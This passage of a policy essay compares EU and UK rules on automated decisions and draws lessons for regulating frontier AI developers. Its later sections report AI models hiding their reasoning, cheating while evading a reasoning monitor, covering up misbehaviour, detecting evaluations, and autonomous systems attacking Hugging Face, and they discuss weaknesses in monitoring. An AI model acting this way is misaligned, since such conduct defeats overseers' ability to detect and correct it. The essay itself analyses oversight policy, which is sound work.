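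EDRi (2026) predicts that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, while human intervention becomes a formality. This is already partly true of online lending. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE thinks the package doesn't go far enough. Its *Digital omnibus* (2026) calls the package "largely an administrative clean-up" that leaves the rules most important to AI businesses mostly intact, although it doesn't single out Article 22.

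The member states' first compromise text, which EDRi analysed in March, deleted the amendment. By 21 May a later compromise, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), had brought it back in a different form. The later text restores the "right not to be subject" and puts the exceptions in the same paragraph. Its preamble keeps the Commission's main point that a firm may automate a decision even if a person could make it.

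| Version | Starting point | Does a possible human decision count against automation under a contract? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, in force since 2018 | Right not to be subject to solely automated decisions | Yes, according to the regulators' guidelines |
| Commission, November 2025 | Automation allowed only under an exception | No |
| Council's first compromise, early 2026 | Article 22 unchanged | Yes, as now |
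| Council compromise, May 2026 | Right not to be subject, with exceptions in the same paragraph | No |
| United Kingdom, since February 2026 | Automation allowed with safeguards, unless it uses sensitive data | The firm no longer needs the contract exception |

The May version keeps the word "right", so it would not end the old dispute over whether Article 22 is a right or a prohibition. It does weaken one argument Thouvenin and colleagues made for reading the article as only a right to object, because the disclosure duties refer to the article's first paragraph, which would now include the exceptions.

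EU ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating mandate on 21 October. The Council had revised the package several times since May, so the mandate's exact wording may differ from the May text. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft mandate of 22 June, lists last-minute changes to the GDPR provisions, and none concerns Article 22. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that the GDPR part changed again in October, to require a report on how the obligations affect small companies. White summarises the mandate without mentioning automated decisions. The mandate therefore probably contains something close to the May wording, but this is too uncertain to justify firms redesigning their systems.

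Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate. Germany's reported objections concerned cookies and the lack of an impact assessment, so the split between governments does not seem to have been over Article 22.

The European Parliament has not adopted a position, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), the draft largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee text. Parliament may therefore resist the Council on this point, though the draft doesn't bind the members who will vote on it. Rudl expects Parliament's position in February 2027. Negotiations can start only after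 that, so the package will miss the end-of-2026 deadline that EU leaders set in March.

### Comparing Britain with the EU

Until the EU changes Article 22, researchers can treat the difference between British and EU law as a natural experiment, in which a law changes for one group but not for a similar one. They could compare how much automation grew in Britain after February 2026 with how much it grew in the EU over the same period. If the share of applications that lenders decided automatically rose from 60 to 72 per cent in Britain and from 58 to 65 per cent in the EU, the British increase would be five percentage points larger.

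Those five points might have nothing to do with the law. British wages might have risen faster, for example, making reviewers more expensive. Decisions that use sensitive data provide a useful check, because Britain still restricts them. The table adds invented figures for life insurers that use health data.

| Type of decision | Increase in Britain | Increase in the EU | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
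| Loans, without sensitive data | 12 points | 7 points | 5 points |
| Life insurance, with health data | 4 points | 3 points | 1 point |

If wages or other national changes affected both industries equally, they would account for one of the five points, and the reform for the other four. Banks and insurers differ in many ways, so a comparison within one company would be better. A bank that lends in both Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland could compare its own branches, as long as it doesn't use the same process in both places.

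Existing surveys don't contain the data needed. Researchers would need firms' records of individual decisions and reviews from well before February 2026, along with later repayments, complaints and corrections. Critics of Article 22 claim that it prevents *useful* automation, so a rise in automated decisions would support them only if decisions became faster or cheaper without becoming less accurate.

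Firms' own descriptions of their decisions would be especially misleading. Before the reform, a British firm that didn't qualify for an exception had a reason to call a decision human even if an employee had only clicked "confirm". It can now call the same decision automated and add the safeguards. A survey would count this as new automation even though neither the software nor the employee's work had changed. Records of review times would distinguish such relabelling from real changes in how decisions were made.

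Timing is another problem because British firms knew the final text in June 2025 and could prepare, while EU firms may already be planning for a looser Article 22. Companies with customers in both places may keep the stricter process everywhere. The EU has also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which could encourage automation there and hide part of any British increase. American firms could serve as a second comparison group, but Rijo notes that California's rules on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027.

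A later comparison would be even harder. The Council's June draft would amend fourteen articles of the GDPR, and if they all change together, researchers will struggle to separate the effect of Article 22 from that of the other changes, as they did in 2018. The clearest period for a comparison therefore began in February 2026 and will end when the Omnibus takes effect, or earlier if firms act in anticipation. Lenders that did not record how long their reviewers spent on each file in 2025 can't reconstruct those times now.

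## What does this record suggest for rules on frontier AI?

Governments have begun to regulate the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Older rules on automated decisions suggest roughly what to expect. Those rules changed systems mainly when the duty was specific, the firm could not decide for itself whether the duty applied, and a court or regulator could see the evidence while the system was still in use. A rule on frontier AI should change how companies build and use their models if it meets these conditions, and should mostly produce documents if it doesn't.

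The table matches the new duties with their closest older counterparts. SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER are bills before the US Congress.

| What the developer must do | Rules for frontier AI | Closest older case | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe its models and precautions | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, EU code of practice | Bias audits of hiring tools in New York City | Some employers published audits, but no documented correction of a tool followed |
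| Have people oversee the AI | EU AI Act, SAFE | Article 22 of the GDPR | Little evidence that firms added effective reviewers |
| Let outsiders inspect | EU AI Act, all three bills | Uber's appeal case in Amsterdam | Uber could not show what its reviewers had contributed |
| Stop or delay a model | EU AI Act, all three bills | Austria's 2020 ban on the AMAS job-seeker scores | The employment service never revived the system |

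The forecast is best supported for duties to publish, because several older rules worked the same way. It is least supported for powers to stop a model, because authorities seldom blocked an automated system before it was fully in use.

### Duties to describe

California's *SB 53*, which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, requires large developers to write, implement and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to the law firm ZwillGen, developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours in some cases. An incident is critical if a model's behaviour causes or materially risks death, serious injury or loss of control over the system.

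New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The main difference is that New York's law creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, and this office can make rules as well as enforce the law (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The office could specify what a framework must contain, which would make the duty much less open-ended than California's.

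The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter calls for developers to send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each new model. They should also have outside evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or no suitable evaluator can be found. Meta declined to sign the code but must still comply with the AI Act.

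All these rules are much clearer about coverage than New York City's hiring law, which lets an employer avoid the audit by giving its software's score too little weight. According to IRMI, an insurance publisher, the RAISE Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) adds that the main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A company can't easily hide that it has crossed the computing threshold, because outsiders can estimate how many chips it owns. For example, 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would reach the threshold in about 29 days. Null compliance, in which outsiders can't count violations because they don't know whom a law covers, should therefore be a much smaller problem here.

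Each developer decides what it must do by writing its own framework. According to the California Legislature, SB 53 penalises a large developer that fails to comply with that framework. A promise to "consider appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a promise to delay any model that fails a named test. The law therefore gives developers a reason to write vaguely, which is the response Lauren Edelman's theory of formal compliance would predict.

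An early dispute was about this kind of wording. In February 2026, Fortune reported an allegation by The Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work alone for long periods. Whether OpenAI had broken the law therefore depended on the meaning of a sentence it had written itself.

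SB 53's fines are also small for companies of this size, at no more than $1 million per violation. If a developer lost $10 million in sales for each day it delayed a model, even a fine it was certain to receive would cost it less than a three-hour delay. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, which is €1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of €40 billion. A fine that large could matter, as long as the regulator doesn't accept paperwork as proof of compliance.

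Incident reports under SB 53 go to the state, not the public. California will publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027. Until then outsiders have no official count, and even the totals will not show which company had which incident. A low total could mean that few incidents happened or that few companies reported them.

### Duties to have people review

The AI Act comes closest to the GDPR in its rules for high-risk uses, which include hiring and lending. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions made using a high-risk system a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

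These articles regulate how models are used, regardless of the model, so both could apply if a bank used a frontier model to assess loan applicants. Article 86 also closes a gap in the GDPR, because it covers decisions *based on* a system's output even if an employee, such as a loan officer, makes the final choice.

Coverage still depends partly on the provider, which can assess its own system as not high-risk if the system performs only a narrow or preparatory task. But systems that profile people don't qualify for this exemption, so the provider of a typical credit score could not use it.

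Nobody can yet say whether Article 14 works better than the GDPR's standard of meaningful human involvement. Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk category, so it will probably be of little use before those dates.

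Human review inside AI companies faces a problem of scale that no lender had. Frontier models now work as agents, which carry out long tasks by writing code and using other software. If a company's agents take a million actions a day and a person needs ten seconds to check each one, the company needs about 347 people working eight-hour days. If monitoring software flags one action in a thousand, one person can check the flagged actions in under three hours, but won't see any problems the software missed.

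This makes the monitor more important than the reviewer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists a three-week test of Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026 and a test of OpenAI's, conducted with Redwood Research, in October. Both tests found new vulnerabilities. The careful hotline workers in Allegheny County would not have helped here, because they caught errors by checking original records that the software did not control.

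### Can a model's own reasoning serve as the explanation?

Many frontier models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This looks like a ready-made solution to the problem of explanation because, unlike a post-hoc explanation, a chain of thought can affect the answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested how complete these accounts were. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note giving a supposed correct answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, it had evidently used it, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. In the other cases, a reader would have seen a plausible argument that left out the main cause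 of the answer.

Both models are now old, and a model can easily use a short hint without writing anything down. In August 2025 METR ran a similar test with harder clues, which a model could use only by working through several steps. The reasoning then nearly always showed what the model was doing. So stated reasoning seems more likely to reveal complicated misconduct, which a model has to plan, than a bias in a yes-or-no decision, which is what a refused loan applicant would worry about.

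Training can also make a model's reasoning less reliable as evidence. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, also from 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI gave a monitor access to a model's reasoning as the model worked on coding tasks. The monitor caught 95 per cent of the cheating, compared with 60 per cent when it saw only the model's actions. The researchers then penalised the model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide the intention and often went on cheating. A rule that required clean-looking reasoning could have the same effect.

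The question has become more urgent in 2026. METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended that companies protect their monitoring tools as closely as other critical security systems. The evaluator Apollo Research is now investigating four questions at OpenAI, including whether reasoning about sabotage would be detectable.

### Who gets to look inside?

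Researchers who studied lenders and employers mostly worked from letters, websites and court files. Since autumn 2026, a few outsiders have had much better access to AI companies, mainly because of voluntary promises the companies made after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. It argued that some safety-relevant material is too commercially sensitive or too useful to attackers to publish, so evaluators should see it and report their conclusions. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require some redactions (Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent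 chez Anthropic* (2026)).

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their terms differ a good deal. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, while METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The other two have published their terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares these terms with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

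| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Employee-like | Limited to agreed areas | A handful of models and selected safety tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models used only inside the company |

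OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

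One of Apollo's conditions shows how much the wording matters. If an engineer tells an assessor that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, Apollo may publish this only once OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so, which is useful, but readers still don't learn whether the monitor was off. By contrast, the appeal judges in Amsterdam treated gaps in Uber's evidence as a reason to rule against the company.

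### What the assessors have found so far

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best early evidence on whether a developer's published account stands up to checking. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a section in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, so the review probably improved the document. The review gave Anthropic no reason to change its models, since both thought the risk was very low.

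In the next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic applied that threshold itself, just as a bank decides for itself whether Article 22 applies, but here an outsider with access to internal evidence could disagree in public.

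It is less clear how far readers can check that disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. This is better than a bare claim of trade secrecy, but no court or authority reviewed the redactions. The EU's Court of Justice now requires such a review when a firm wants to withhold the logic of a credit score.

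There is one fairly clear sign that inspection changed a system. When METR and Redwood Research began testing OpenAI's monitoring, it did not cover reinforcement-learning runs. OpenAI has since written, in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, that it monitors every such run for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may have already planned this change, so the timing does not prove that the test caused it. Still, this is stronger evidence of an effect than researchers found for New York's published bias audits, and the change came within months.

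None of these findings shows that SB 53 works, because the law does not require outside audits. The law firm Steptoe notes that earlier California proposals would have required them, along with a "kill switch" for some models. The companies may have allowed outside scrutiny because of the Hugging Face attack, pressure from rivals or fear of stricter laws. They also signed a White House accord promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and the White House has given them until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

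Money could weaken the assessors' independence. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Anthropic has also made the consultancy Accenture an evaluator, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, so it has more commercial interest in the industry's success than a nonprofit that takes no fees.

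### Enforcement and the pace of new models

The fine against Uber came six years after the drivers complained and about four years after the last incident it covered. A credit model can stay in use for much of that time, but a frontier model probably won't. If a developer releases a major model every four months, it will have released 18 more by the time a six-year case ends.

Voluntary review is faster, but reviewers already struggle to keep up with new models. METR published its assessment of Anthropic's July models on 5 November, just over 16 weeks after the date the assessment covered. By then METR had evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, before its release. If METR had found the July models dangerous, the warning would have come too late to stop Anthropic from using them.

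The gap may be growing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the old pace, models would advance as much during the 18 months a rule takes to start as they previously did in three years. At 1.3 times, they would advance as much as they previously did in just under two years.

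SB 53's deadlines of 15 days and 24 hours suit this pace much better than complaints under the GDPR did. But they only make sure the state learns of an incident quickly. California would still have to prove a violation in court before it could collect a penalty.

### Powers to inspect and to stop

The EU already has some of the powers that American reformers want. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and, if necessary, require a provider to restrict or withdraw one. These powers are too new to have much of a record. On paper they are stronger than Article 22, because the Commission can examine a model without waiting for a complaint.

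The three American bills compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) would create similar powers under a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, roughly putting the Trump administration's current practice into law. It relies on independent organisations for testing, as does the FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before even internal use. It would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people.

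All three would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place. None has passed. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the floor of the House of Representatives.

SAFE would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

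A bill that mentions blocking a model's release may not make blocking it easier. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and the draft leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today. A power to stop a model does little good if the government must first win a case that takes longer than the model's useful life.

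The older record offers only modest support for such powers. Austria's authority prohibited AMAS before advisers had to use it, and the system never returned, even after the employment service won in court. So a stop order can be effective, but it can also end a system that a court later finds lawful. A mistaken order could cost a frontier developer billions, so companies would fight one much harder than the employment service did.

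### Where the comparison breaks down

Frontier AI is easier to regulate than credit scoring in some ways and harder in others. The biggest advantage for regulators is that there are few frontier AI companies. Europe's data protection authorities are responsible for every lender, employer and platform in the EU and can investigate only a few of them. A regulator with 200 evaluators could place 20 in each of ten AI companies. The low enforcement rate under Article 22 is therefore a poor guide to what a well-funded regulator of frontier AI could do.

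On the other hand, there is often nobody to complain. A borrower knows when she has been refused a loan, and just over 170 drivers backed the complaint against Uber. If a model disables a monitor inside a company, no customer is told. Employees may be the only people who know, which is why SB 53 forbids developers to adopt policies that stop certain staff from reporting serious dangers. Whistleblowers have to raise the alarm, as applicants and drivers did under the GDPR, but at more personal risk.

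A frontier model is also much harder to test than a credit model. Researchers could run a credit model on 3,000 refused applicants and measure how often an explanation held up. A points table scores an auditor's invented applicant exactly as it would score a real one. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of inputs or results, and it may detect that it is being tested. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave.

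Frontier models can in principle be checked before release, which was rarely true of automated decisions under the GDPR. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. Companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them. A rule that applies only at release would not cover that period, when the risk may be greatest.

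The last difference is that a catastrophe can't be remedied the way a wrongly refused loan can, by the bank reconsidering or a court ordering compensation. Evidence that fines came late but changed later behaviour is mildly encouraging for lending, but almost irrelevant to a harm that must be prevented the first time.

### Disclosure first or binding limits?

The case for starting with disclosure is that nobody yet knows which limits to write. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that embedded evaluation has no settled standards. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, she objected that the original bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). A fixed test could also be obsolete within a year. California's SB 53 followed this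 reasoning and drew on a state report that strongly emphasized transparency (MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*).

Disclosure also gives outsiders material to scrutinise. METR could criticise Anthropic's survey because Anthropic had written down its argument. Published audits let the State Comptroller show how little New York City had checked. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan's research on privacy officers suggests that open-ended duties can lead good companies to build real expertise, whereas detailed duties lead them to fill in forms.

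But companies that already publish their safety policies lose little when a law requires them to, so a company's support for a law is weak evidence that the law will change its behavior. Anthropic supported SB 53, according to the California Assembly, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it.

A coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Public Citizen made the opposite case in a September 2026 letter to US Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition asked for safety standards that the government sets and enforces, and for mandatory independent audits, because voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". The terms of the OpenAI pilots support this claim, since OpenAI decides what Transluce may see and Transluce may not publish anything about models used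 only inside the company.

On the older evidence, the coalition is right that publication alone seldom changes a system, but a binding limit doesn't guarantee change either. Courts read Article 22 as a prohibition, and violations carry large fines, yet many firms treated it as satisfied once a person appeared somewhere in the process. The limits that worked were those where someone could demand proof of compliance. Compulsory inspection therefore looks more valuable than a longer list of documents or a stricter rule that companies apply to themselves, and lawmakers can require it before they settle every safety standard.

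SAFE's phrase "meaningful human oversight" risks repeating the trouble with Article 22 unless the regulator defines it in numbers. Suppose a company's agents submit 2,000 changes a day to the code that trains its next model, and 20 engineers must approve them. Each engineer would have 100 changes to review in an eight-hour day, which leaves less than five minutes per change even if they do nothing else. The regulator could ask for logs of review times and rejections, and for the results of tests with planted faults, which is the same evidence that would expose a token reviewer at a bank.
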